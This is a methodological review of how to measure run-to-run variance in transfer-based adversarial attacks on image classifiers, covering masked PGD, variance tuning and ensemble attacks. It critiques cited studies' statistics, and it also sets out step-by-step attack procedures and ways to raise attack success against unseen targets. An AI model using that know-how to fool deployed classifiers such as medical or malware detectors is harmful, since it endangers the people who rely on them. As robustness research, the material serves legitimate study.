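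Both deepfake studies use this correction. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, AutoAttack transferred 2.3 points worse from transformers to CNNs than from CNNs to transformers. The p-value for this difference is about 0.04 before correction and 0.28 after correction for all 19 tests in the study, so the study does not count it as a finding.

### The chance of winning a single run

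With enough runs, even a tiny difference between two attacks becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose judging methods by P(A > B), the probability that A beats B in a single run. They run both methods k times, using the same data split and seeds within each pair of runs, and estimate the probability as the fraction of pairs in which A does better. Bootstrapping the pairs gives a confidence interval.

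Their rule requires the interval to lie entirely above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and its upper end to exceed 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements in their five tasks. They calculate that 29 runs of each method are enough to detect a true probability of 0.75 with false positive and false negative rates of 5%. By the same formula, detecting a true probability of 0.55 takes more than 700 runs of each.

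They tested the rule in simulations with 50 runs per method. It found a false difference about 5% of the time and missed a real one about 30% of the time. Comparing only one run of each method found a false difference about 10% of the time and missed a real one about 75% of the time. Comparing averages over 50 runs missed about 90% of real differences. The fixed threshold caused this, rather than the averaging, because a difference counted only if the averages were two standard deviations apart, the size of a typical published improvement.

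If two attacks have independent, normally distributed results with equal spread, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. This is 2.9 points when the standard deviation is 3 points, and 0.29 points when it is 0.3. The rule can therefore accept a tiny improvement in a very stable attack and reject a larger one in an unstable attack, so papers should report the size of the difference along with the probability.

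The second condition is also weaker than it sounds, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed 0.75. If A wins 20 of 29 runs, the estimate is 0.69 and the interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.86, so A passes.

A researcher may want to show that two attacks are equally good, for example that one works as well as another that needs more compute. A non-significant difference does not show this, because it can also result from too few runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend fixing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and claiming equivalence only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. They applied this to an earlier experiment by Knopov with two runs per method. Even if the methods were truly identical, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence, and an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method.

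### How little five runs show about the spread

All of these tools depend on an estimate of the spread, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few runs. If the results are normally distributed, the chi-square distribution gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimated one.

| Number of runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 times | 6.3 times |
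| 5 | 0.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 0.8 times | 1.5 times |

If five surrogates give an estimated standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could be from 1.8 to 8.6 points. Five runs can give a useful average, but they can't show that one attack is more stable than another unless the difference in spread is very large.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what can happen when researchers have no estimate of run-to-run variance. They trained language models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new training data because the scores did not improve. Then they repeated one training run with two other seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain, while the margin of error from the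 choice of questions was ±3.4 points.

Their standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain. Two scores are nearly equal and the other is much lower, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that training occasionally fails, perhaps in one run out of three. The table above does not apply to such results, because they are not normally distributed. A researcher who had done only the first and third runs would have estimated a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Reporting every run's result makes such failures visible.

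Estimates of single variance components can be just as misleading. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, each seed also selected the topic of the task. Differences between topics seemed to explain 2% of the variance with three seeds and 69% with nine. The same could happen in an attack experiment whose seed also selects the images or target classes, which is a reason to give each source of variance its own seed.

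Researchers often use a small pilot experiment to decide how many runs they need. If the pilot underestimates the variance, the main experiment will be too small. In experiments by Knopov and Shvai, this happened much less often when they planned with an upper confidence limit for the pilot's variance instead of the estimate itself. Using the upper limit makes the main experiment larger, because the required number of runs grows with the square of the assumed standard deviation. Doubling that assumption quadruples the number of surrogates to train.

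## Does restricting the surrogate's output classes make results more stable?

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on real image-recognition services, points out that the surrogate and the target use the same labels in most transfer experiments. In practice, an attacker may know only some of the target's labels. For example, someone attacking a hospital's skin-disease classifier might train a surrogate on ten diagnoses, only six of which the target uses.

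Richards and colleagues studied attacks under such conditions, which they consider relevant to medicine and malware detection. They found that an attack's success was hard to predict from what the surrogate and target models had in common. To address this, they proposed masked PGD, which hides random subsets of the surrogate's output classes during the attack.

Masked PGD could make results more stable in two ways, either of which could happen without the other. The average success rate might stop depending on how many classes the models share, or repeated runs with the same number of shared classes might give more similar success rates.

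### When the models share only some classes

Class overlap is the share of output classes that the surrogate and target have in common. For each combination of class overlap and shared training data, Richards and colleagues ran PGD five times on CIFAR-100 and measured the drop in the target's accuracy.

The standard deviation between runs grew as the models shared fewer classes. Richards and colleagues publish these deviations only as heat maps, without printing the values. The average success rate also changed with class overlap, though not in the same way on every dataset.

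Some growth in the spread is to be expected with any attack. Suppose that each run draws the shared classes afresh, and that success rates for single classes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over 10 classes drawn from 100 then varies between runs with a standard deviation of

20/√10 · √(1 − 10/100),

or 6 points. With 50 shared classes it would be 2 points, and with all 100 it would be zero, because there is only one possible draw. The 20 points are invented, but classes do differ in how easy they are to attack.

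Using fewer classes also leaves fewer test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so ten classes provide 1,000. The sampling error from the images alone can then reach 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 points for the full test set.

The measure also adds variation, because a target trained on ten very different classes will label more clean images correctly than one trained on ten kinds of flowers and trees, so its accuracy can drop further. Hiding some of the surrogate's logits doesn't change the number of test images or the target's clean accuracy. It could reduce the variation from the draw of classes only by making easy and hard classes more alike.

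### How masked PGD works

Ordinary PGD usually makes the image look more like whichever wrong class is closest. Masked PGD changes the calculation as follows.

1. Draw a random mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each of the surrogate's classes.
2. Multiply the logits by the mask. Classes with a one keep their logit, and classes with a zero get a logit of 0.
3. Compute the loss from the masked logits and take the PGD step, staying within the perturbation budget.
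4. Repeat this with new masks until there are 100 results, and average the perturbations.

With 250 steps and 100 masks, this takes 25,000 gradient calculations. Richards and colleagues report 250,000, which looks like a mistake unless the attack has another factor of ten that they do not describe.

The mask is meant to stop the attack from relying on one easy rival class. Each mask imitates a target that lacks some of the surrogate's classes. Suppose the surrogate was trained on deer and horses, and the target on deer but not horses. Plain PGD may change a picture of a deer so that the surrogate classifies it as a horse. The target has no horse label, so it may still classify the picture as a deer. If some masks hide the horse class, the attack also has to find changes that work against other rival classes.

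Untargeted attacks tend to end in a few nearby classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that 71% of the adversarial examples that transferred landed in one of the five classes the model had ranked highest for the clean image. The correct class is normally one of those five, which leaves about four of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes for each image. But the models in that study shared all their classes, so it can't show what happens when the target lacks the wrong class that the surrogate ranks highest.

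Because masked PGD averages over masks, it can change the image less than plain PGD does under the same budget. For example, if 75 masks push a pixel up and 25 push it down by the same amount, the average moves it up by only half that amount. Smaller changes could lower the success rate regardless of which classes the models share, so a fair comparison should report the size of the final perturbations as well as the budget.

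### A class with a logit of zero is still there

Multiplying a class's logit by zero leaves the class in the softmax, where a logit of 0 adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum, so the hidden class still receives some of the probability. To remove it completely, the attacker would have to leave it out of the sum or replace its logit with a very large negative number.

A three-class example shows the difference. Given a picture of a cat, a surrogate outputs logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "lorry". The gradient columns in the table give the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For cross-entropy, this is the softmax value of the class, with 1 subtracted if the class is correct. The attack pushes a logit down if its entry is negative and up if it is positive.

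| Treatment of "dog" | Softmax: cat | Softmax: dog | Softmax: lorry | Gradient: cat | Gradient: dog | Gradient: lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | −0.295 | +0.259 | +0.035 |
| Logit multiplied by zero | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | −0.156 | 0 | +0.042 |
| Removed | 0.953 | none | 0.047 | −0.047 | none | +0.047 |

With all three classes, the attack puts most of its upward push into "dog", the easy rival to "cat". Multiplying the dog logit by zero stops this, because the logit then stays at 0 whatever the pixels are. But "dog" still has 11% of the probability, more than "lorry", so the attack can raise the loss simply by lowering "cat". It therefore gives "cat" almost four times as much weight as "lorry". When "dog" is removed entirely, the two remaining classes have equal and opposite weights.

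This can reverse the direction in which PGD changes a pixel. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the cat logit by 1 unit and the lorry logit by 2, then multiplying "dog" by zero gives a gradient of 2 × 0.042 − 0.156, or about −0.07, so PGD darkens the pixel. Removing "dog" gives 2 × 0.047 − 0.047, or about +0.05, so PGD brightens it.

The size of the leftover also depends on an arbitrary offset in the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax values unchanged, so a surrogate with logits of −3, −4 and −6 makes the same predictions as the one above. But if the mask sets its dog logit to 0, "dog" gets 95% of the probability and becomes the predicted class. A surrogate with logits of 7, 6 and 4 also makes the same predictions before masking, but afterwards "dog" gets only 0.1%, so multiplying by zero works almost as well as removing the class. Two surrogates with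 identical predictions could therefore produce different masked attacks.

Multiplying by zero is not necessarily worse than true removal. An attack that mainly weakens the evidence for the correct class depends less on which other classes exist, which helps when the target is unknown. True removal also needs an exception for the correct class, because the loss would otherwise be infinite. But readers may take the name "masked" to mean that the surrogate behaves as if it had never had the hidden classes, and the arithmetic shows that it doesn't. Repeating the experiment with true removal would therefore test a different attack.

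### Steadier averages or closer runs?

Masking can keep the average steady as class overlap changes without changing the spread between repeated runs. Saying that masking removes the variance mistakes a steadier average for a smaller spread. The invented results below illustrate the difference, with each entry giving the mean and standard deviation over many runs.

| Class overlap | Plain PGD | Masked PGD |
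|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% ± 5 points | 25% ± 5 points |
| 50% | 30% ± 5 points | 25% ± 5 points |
| 75% | 60% ± 5 points | 25% ± 5 points |

When all the runs are pooled, the variance is the sum of two parts: the variance of the three averages and the variance between runs at the same overlap. For plain PGD these are 150 and 25, so the standard deviation is √175, or 13.2 points. For masked PGD the first part is zero, so the standard deviation is √25, or 5 points. Masking therefore reduces the pooled standard deviation by more than half, but repeated runs at the same overlap still have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as with plain PGD.

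Richards and colleagues have strong evidence that, with masked PGD, the attack's average success no longer depended on how many classes the surrogate and target shared. They present the masked result as a reliable estimate of a lower bound on the attack's success. This is useful to an attacker who does not know the target's classes.

The evidence about repeated runs is weaker. Richards and colleagues show the spread of masked PGD only for Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images, and again only as a heat map without values. For CIFAR-100, they show that the spread of plain PGD grows as overlap falls, but give no masked results to compare it with. They ran the ImageNet check only once, so it cannot show any spread.

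Five runs per setting also give only a rough standard deviation. If two attacks each have five independent, normally distributed results, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A difference that recurs across a heat map's many settings would be more convincing than one in a single cell. With twenty independent settings of five runs each, a ratio of about 1.25 between the pooled standard deviations would be enough. Readers could calculate this ratio if the numbers were published.

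A smaller spread can also result from a weaker attack. If masking halved every result, a success rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points would become 30% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The runs would be closer together in percentage points, but just as scattered relative to their average. A paper should therefore show the mean next to the standard deviation.

A lower bound for a single attack has to allow for the spread between runs as well as the unknown overlap, because an attacker gets only one result, from one surrogate against one target. In the invented example, masked PGD has a mean of 25% at every overlap, but about one attacker in six would still get less than 20%.

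### What a budget of 0.3 allows

Richards and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, which is about 76 of 255 levels and nearly five times the common budget of 16. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for handwritten digits, which are almost entirely black and white, but only 8 levels for the colour images of CIFAR-10.

Changes of 76 levels can damage what the picture shows. About half of Ozbulak and colleagues' images were "fragile" and changed label under noise or brightness shifts of half that size. A target model may therefore misclassify an image because the changes made it hard to recognize, regardless of the surrogate's contribution.

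This weakens the main result because random noise ignores the surrogate, so its average success rate cannot depend on how many classes the surrogate shares with the target. An attack that had stopped using information from the surrogate would therefore also be expected to have a constant average. Showing that masked PGD does better than this requires comparing it with noise of the same size at every level of overlap.

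A large budget can also hide differences between runs. If an attack brings the target's accuracy close to zero every time, the results can hardly vary, except through the target's clean accuracy. At 16 levels, the same attack might succeed on half the images and vary much more. The steady average and the size of the spread may both differ at the usual budget.

### Training the surrogate on fewer classes

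Masked PGD hides classes from a network that has already learned them. An attacker could also train the surrogate on fewer classes, which changes the features the network learns. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) that this usually weakens the attack.

They attacked three downloaded ImageNet classifiers. They collected about two million images from Flickr and Google's image search so that the surrogates would share no training images with these targets. They then trained surrogates with 2, 14 or 25 classes, such as tanks, koalas and submarines. Ten of the 25 labels do not exist in ImageNet. To generate the perturbations, they trained a second network instead of using PGD. This network turns random noise into perturbations that fool the surrogates on many different images.

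The table shows the targets' average accuracy loss, in percentage points, when the attack used several surrogates together. The surrogates in the last column were downloaded ImageNet models with the same classes and training data as the targets.

| Surrogates | 2 classes | 14 classes | 25 classes | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
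| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

(The original results give 24 classes where the description of the experiment gives 25.)

With three surrogates, increasing the number of classes from 2 to 25 raised the accuracy loss by 20 points. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a classifier with few classes can rely on features that have little to do with the object. For example, detecting water may be enough to distinguish a submarine from everything else. A perturbation that disrupts such features may not affect a network trained on a thousand classes.

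Part of the improvement could come from more training data. Each class came with about 1,000 training images, so the 25-class surrogates were trained on almost twice as many images as the 14-class ones. A cleaner experiment would hold the total number of images constant while varying the number of classes.

With four surrogates, the effect of the number of classes nearly disappears. Going from 14 to 25 classes gained 2.4 points for one group and lost 2.9 points for the other, while adding a ResNet-34 to the three 14-class surrogates gained 21 points. Jalwana and colleagues report a single number for each combination, without error bars, and they evaluated the attacks on images from only six classes. Differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance, but the 21-point gain is less likely to be.

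They also reversed the roles, using the ImageNet models as surrogates and attacking the smaller classifiers. On average, targets with 2 classes lost 31 points of accuracy, targets with 14 lost 38, and targets with 25 lost 50. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust. The pattern wasn't uniform, though. With three surrogates, targets with 25 classes lost only 27 points and targets with 14 classes lost 44. (The published averages match the detailed results only if the 27 has changed places with a 32 elsewhere in the table, but the order is the same either way.)

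The conclusion about robustness also does not account for how much accuracy a model can lose before it is merely guessing. The two-class models had about 92% accuracy on clean validation images, 42 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The 25-class models had about 82%, which is 78 points above the 4% expected from guessing. By this rough measure, the attack removed about three quarters of the two-class models' advantage over guessing but less than two thirds of the 25-class models'. The same problem affects any experiment that measures a drop in accuracy while changing the number of classes.

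The study offers no direct evidence on the stability of results, because measuring run-to-run variance would require retraining each group of surrogates several times. It does show why a surrogate trained on fewer classes can't simply replace one with masked outputs. A network trained on 100 classes still has the features for all of them when a mask hides 50 of its outputs, whereas a network trained on only 50 may never have learned some of those features.

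An attacker may be able to build a surrogate that has few output classes but features learned from many. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* notes that attackers with little computing power can start from a public model trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. Comparing such a surrogate with one trained from scratch on the same few classes would show whether the small number of outputs or the narrow training makes the results worse.

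Two models with the same classes can still differ in how often each class appeared in their training data. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tested attacks in which the surrogate and target differed in data source, architecture and class balance. A mismatch in class balance could greatly reduce an attack's success, and it was easier to get images misclassified as the rarer class than as the more common one. Models that differ only in class balance have 100% class overlap, so reporting overlap alone can make them look more alike than they are.

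### Attacks between models with no labels in common

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer…?* shows that attacks can work between models that share no labels, even when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. An attack therefore doesn't always fail when the target lacks the rival class it relied on.

The study combined ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "bird" and "big cat", and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the targets. In an easier version, the surrogates and targets both had some dogs, cats and vehicles, but never the same kinds. In a harder version, the surrogates had all the dogs and the targets had all the cats and vehicles.

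Before the attack, the attacker runs the target on clean images from each of the surrogate's classes and records its predictions. If the target labels many lizards "snake", "lizard" can stand in for "snake". The attacker uses the surrogate to make an image look more like a lizard, hoping the target will classify it as a snake. With a budget of 16/255, this worked reliably for a variety of target classes. Attacks on the surrogate's inner layers tended to do better than attacks on its output.

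This requires a small number of queries to the target, so it is not a pure transfer attack in the usual sense, but it still complicates the argument for masking. Pushing an image toward a class the target lacks can still be useful, because the target may have a similar class. In the earlier example, the target could classify a deer image pushed toward "horse" as a cow. Masking "horse" in the surrogate would then remove a useful direction. Masking should help most when the target has no class similar to the surrogate's top rival class, and it might do harm when the target has one.

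*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes another way to attack without a matching label. A trained network receives an example image of the desired class and adds features of that image to the picture under attack. The attack worked on 800 ImageNet classes that the network had not seen in training, where earlier methods had success rates near zero, and on classifiers trained on other datasets. The surrogate's output classes matter less in this attack because the example image defines the target.

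Both studies test whether an attack can succeed without shared labels. Neither shows how much retraining the models or dividing the classes differently would change its success rate. In the experiment with 30 broad classes, another random division would change which stand-ins are available, so a target class could lose a good one.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of masked PGD since 2021. Suya and colleagues cite Richards and colleagues in their review, and the later studies described above change the classes or data used to train the surrogate. None of them masks the output classes of an already trained surrogate and then measures the spread between runs.

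A direct test would train perhaps twenty surrogate–target pairs at each of several levels of class overlap, drawing new classes and new initial weights for every pair. It would use the same images for each pair and apply four kinds of perturbation: plain PGD, masked PGD with logits multiplied by zero, masked PGD with the classes truly removed, and random noise. The budgets should include both 16/255 and 0.3, and the perturbations should have the same final size, because averaging over masks can shrink them.

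Using the same pairs for every attack makes it easier to compare their spreads, because the Pitman–Morgan test can then be used. Let X be the success rate of plain PGD on a pair and Y that of masked PGD. The covariance of X + Y with X − Y equals the variance of X minus the variance of Y. A clear correlation between the sum and the difference across pairs therefore means that the attacks differ in run-to-run variance, and if it is positive, masked PGD has the smaller variance. The test should be run separately at each level of overlap, since pooling the levels would again count an average that changes less between levels as a smaller spread.

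## What else reduces the variance, and at what cost?

"Variance tuning" and "variance-reduced" attacks steady the gradient from step to step within a single attack. They aim to raise the average success rate, not to make repeated runs more alike. Filtering out fragile images and using paired designs change the test rather than the attack. Methods that combine several surrogates are more likely to make the attack itself vary less between runs, but researchers have rarely measured whether they do.

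### How variance tuning works

Variance tuning borrows an idea from neural network training. Training computes each gradient on a small random batch of images, so the gradient's direction varies from step to step. Variance-reduction methods reduce this variation so that training finishes sooner. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, adapted this idea to attacks such as MI-FGSM.

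1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image.
2. Add a correction saved from the previous step.
3. Add the rescaled sum to the momentum, and move each pixel according to the sign of the result.
4. Draw 20 random images around the one from which the step started, with each pixel up to 24 brightness levels away. Average their gradients and subtract the gradient at the starting image. The difference is the correction for the next step.

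Wang and He call this difference the gradient variance, although it is not a variance in the statistical sense. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +3 but the average over the neighbouring images is −1, so the correction is −4. If the gradient is still +3 at the next step, adding the correction gives −1, so (ignoring momentum) the attack follows the neighbourhood average and darkens the pixel instead of brightening it.

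All the neighbouring gradients come from the same surrogate, so retraining it can still change the result. Variance tuning also adds a source of randomness, the choice of neighbours. Even so, it might make results depend less on the surrogate's seed, because it filters out some of the surrogate's quirks. This is an inference, because Wang and He's main comparison gives only one success rate for each pair of models.

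The gain in average success rate from variance tuning is clearer. With an Inception-v3 surrogate and an Inception-v4 target, variance tuning raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 43.6% to 71.7%. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, it raised the average over the twelve targets other than the surrogate from 33% to 49%.

Variance tuning is slow because it computes 20 extra gradients per step. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed attacks on 1,000 images with four surrogates. Variance tuning raised the average success rate over eight targets from 45.2% to 64.8%, but increased the running time from 5 to 114 minutes. The Diverse Inputs Method reached the same rate in under 6 minutes.

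### Variance-reduced ensembles

An ensemble attack computes one adversarial image against several surrogates, usually by averaging their losses or logits. The surrogates' gradients often disagree, and SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble) uses the disagreement to correct the average gradient. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SVRE has an average success rate of 66.2%, compared with 66.8% for the plain ensemble. Both averages include the four surrogates, which nearly every image fooled. Over the other nine targets, the average is 51.4% for SVRE and 52.2% for the plain ensemble.

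In the benchmark's results, only one of the four refined ensemble attacks, AdaEA, outperforms the plain ensemble attack, and only by 0.3 points. The benchmark's summary nevertheless states that all four, including SVRE, outperform the plain attack.

Other studies disagree about SVRE. Yang and colleagues found that it raised the average from 72.6% to 79.8% but took about seven times as long to run. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used five surrogates and a budget of 4/255. On standard CNN targets, SVRE reached 48.2% and variance tuning 45.0%, both below plain MI-FGSM's 55.1%. However, MI-FGSM ran for 10 steps, because more steps weakened it, while the other two ran for 200. The three studies also used different surrogates and targets, and none reports the spread between runs for these comparisons.

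### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose that K results each have variance V, and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains K terms of size V and K(K − 1) terms of size ρV. Dividing by K² gives the variance of their average:

V · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ).

This is the earlier formula for repeated runs, rearranged to start with ρV, the part that averaging cannot remove. The table shows the standard deviation of the average when a single result has a standard deviation of 3 points.

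| Correlation | 1 result | 4 results | 20 results | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

With a correlation of 0.5, four surrogates achieve most of the possible reduction, and another sixteen add little. The correlation comes from factors that the surrogates share within a run but that change between runs. If five networks have separate seeds but the same training data, collecting new data can make all five better or worse surrogates. Averaging over the five removes much of the noise from their seeds but not from their shared data.

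The formula describes the average of K separate success rates, so it is only a guide for an ensemble attack, which produces a single image meant to fool all the surrogates. An ensemble attack's success rate can be much higher than those of attacks that use its surrogates individually. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM's success rate against the nine other targets was 52.2% with four surrogates and 27.7% with only one of them, the ResNet-50. Such a large change in the mean can also increase or decrease the spread.

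Averaging a single-surrogate attack's results over many surrogates gives a more precise estimate of how well that attack works. Combining the surrogates creates a new attack, which researchers have to repeat with new surrogates to measure how much its results vary.

### Ensembles of separately trained surrogates

Adding surrogates raises the average success rate, but each one requires another gradient at every step. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with MI-FGSM, attacking 20 networks at once succeeded on 93.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for four networks, but required five times as many gradient calculations. They propose the selective ensemble attack (SEA), which draws four of the 20 networks at random at each step. It reached 88.4% with the same number of gradient calculations as four fixed networks.

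They also measured the spread by running a smaller version of the experiment ten times. The fixed ensemble used the same three networks at every step, while SEA made a new draw of three from four networks each time. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Target | Fixed ensemble | SEA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 73.9% ± 0.66 | 78.9% ± 0.61 |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.1% ± 0.82 | 77.4% ± 0.33 |
| ViT-B | 26.3% ± 0.53 | 30.8% ± 0.41 |
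| Swin-B | 26.8% ± 0.98 | 32.6% ± 0.99 |

SEA raised the means by 4.5 to 6.3 points but hardly changed the spread. Pooled over the four targets, the standard deviation was 0.77 points for the fixed ensemble and 0.64 for SEA, a difference that could easily be chance with ten runs each.

These figures probably understate how much an attacker's results would vary, because Yang and colleagues didn't retrain any network. The repeats of the fixed ensemble apparently differed in which three of the four networks they used. Only four trios are possible, and any two share two networks. For plain averages, choosing three of four networks gives half the standard deviation of drawing three new ones each time. If this holds roughly for ensembles, the spread with new networks would be 1 to 2 points.

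Measuring this directly is expensive. Ten runs with four new surrogates each would require forty trained networks.

### Why diverse surrogates might help

Zheng, Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to mix different kinds of surrogates. They derive an upper bound on an attack's expected failure rate on an unknown target. The bound grows with the failure rate on the surrogates, with the sharpness (how much more often the attack fails if the image changes slightly), and with the discrepancy between the weaknesses of the surrogates and those of the target. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't calculate this discrepancy, but can try to keep it small by using surrogates that cover many kinds of weakness.

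Suppose surrogates of type A succeed 80% of the time against a certain target, and surrogates of type B succeed 20% of the time. An attacker who picks a type at random will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. A mixed ensemble that also succeeded 50% of the time would have the same average, but its result would no longer depend on which type the attacker picked. Zheng, Wu and colleagues similarly argue that diverse surrogates reduce the risk of a poor match.

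Yang and colleagues' results fit this argument. They compared ensembles of four networks from one family with a mixed ensemble of one network from each of four families. On the six targets outside these families, the average success rate was 55% with four VGG networks, 70% with four DenseNets and 72% with the mixed ensemble. An attacker who uses the mixed ensemble does not need to know that VGG networks are poor surrogates for these targets.

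But the diverse ensemble still did worse with fewer members. With three networks instead of four, the mixed ensemble lost 5.3 points over all eight targets, while the single-family ensembles lost 3.6 to 5.2. This may be because each member of a mixture contributes something the others lack.

"Diversity" can also mean almost the opposite of stability. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, define it as the variance of different models' outputs for the same adversarial image. For a squared loss, they show that

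average loss = (average output − correct output)² + variance of the outputs.

For example, suppose the correct output is +1 and any negative output is a mistake. If two models both output −0.5 on an image, the image fools both, and the average loss is 2.25. If they output −2 and +1 on a second image, their average output is still −0.5, but the average loss doubles to 4.5. The second image is the better attack by this measure, but it fools only one of the two models, so its success depends on which one is the target.

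Another of their results, which is closer to the formula for correlated averages, bounds the gap between the image the attack finds and the most transferable image within the budget. The bound shrinks when the attacker uses more surrogates and when the surrogates' weights depend less on one another. If the gap were small in every run, all runs would end near the same maximum average loss and so would be similar. But the bound also grows with the product of the sizes of the layers' weights, which can be enormous in a deep network, so it is probably too loose to be useful for an ensemble of four or five surrogates.

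Yao and colleagues tested their theory by attacking a ResNet-18 with ensembles of up to 18 small surrogate networks. The success rate rose as they added surrogates, but the diversity term was only about a tenth as large as the loss during the attack, and on CIFAR-10 it sometimes fell as the ensemble grew. The improvement therefore came mainly from surrogates that were jointly easier to fool. These experiments tracked average success, so we can only infer that larger ensembles also give steadier results.

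### Many surrogates from one training run

Training many networks separately takes a lot of compute, so some attacks derive several surrogates from one trained network. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) trains that network for just one more round to approximate the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights that favours those that fit the training data well. It then samples several networks from this distribution and attacks their average loss.

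MBA had the highest average success rate, 74.1%, of the eight untargeted ensemble attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. On the nine target models that were not among the four surrogates, its success rate was 63.0%, compared with 52.2% for the plain ensemble. In targeted attacks on the same nine models, MBA succeeded on 24% of images, compared with fewer than 1% for the plain ensemble.

LGV, which trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate, instead uses checkpoints, or copies of the network saved during that training. It succeeded 44.4% of the time on the nine targets, less than the plain ensemble. This comparison may be unfair to LGV. The benchmark lists the same four surrogates for every attack, but LGV fooled one of them, Inception-v3, on only 80.6% of images, so it probably did not attack that network directly. If it used only variants of the ResNet-50, it should be compared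 with the 27.7% success rate of the ResNet-50 alone.

The benchmark gives one success rate per attack and target, so it cannot show whether either method reduces run-to-run variance. The formula suggests that the reduction would be small if the next run retrains the original network. All the sampled networks or checkpoints are derived from that network, so a seed that makes it a poor surrogate will probably affect them all. If their results had a correlation of 0.8, using twenty of them would only reduce a standard deviation of 3 points to 2.7.

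Zheng, Wu and colleagues used both multiple checkpoints and multiple architectures. They trained five networks, some standard and some robust, for 40 more epochs and saved each one after every epoch, which gave 200 surrogates. Their attack, DRAP, uses these one at a time and also searches for images where the loss is flat. It succeeded 80.3% of the time on standard CNN targets, compared with 45.2% for their earlier attack, RAP, which used only the five original networks. The two attacks differ in both their surrogates and how they search for flatness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surrogate diversity. They also report these success rates without the spread between runs.

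Averaging over the 200 checkpoints may reduce the variance little more than averaging over five networks would. If each network's seed caused a standard deviation of 3 points and affected all of its checkpoints equally, averaging over the checkpoints would leave a standard deviation of 3/√5, or about 1.3 points. With 200 separately trained networks, it would be about 0.2 points.

### Averaging finished adversarial examples

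An attacker can also run a separate attack on each of K surrogates and average the finished images pixel by pixel. The average always stays within the budget, and the attacker needs only one surrogate in memory at a time. This takes K complete attacks, with roughly the same number of gradient calculations as an ensemble attack on K surrogates.

The formula for correlated averages applies exactly to the change in each pixel, but not to the success rate. Suppose each attack moves a pixel by 16 levels, up with 60% probability and down otherwise. The change has a mean of +3.2 levels and a standard deviation of 15.7. Averaging ten independent attacks reduces the standard deviation to 5.0 levels, but the mean is still only +3.2, a fifth of the budget. The averaged perturbation varies less between runs but is much weaker, as can happen with masked PGD.

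The attacker could restore the full strength by moving each pixel 16 levels in the direction that most of the attacks chose. With eleven attacks, a pixel that a single attack moves up 60% of the time would then go up 75% of the time. The result is more consistent than a single attack but much less consistent than the plain average.

Masked PGD also hides output classes and uses only one surrogate, so its results cannot isolate the effect of averaging. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train new surrogates for every run and compare averaged and single perturbations of the same final size.

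## Can results on one dataset support a general conclusion?

Richards and colleagues measured how PGD's success depends on what the surrogate and target have in common. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes). The table shows how strongly success correlated with the number of shared classes and with the amount of shared training data.

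| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

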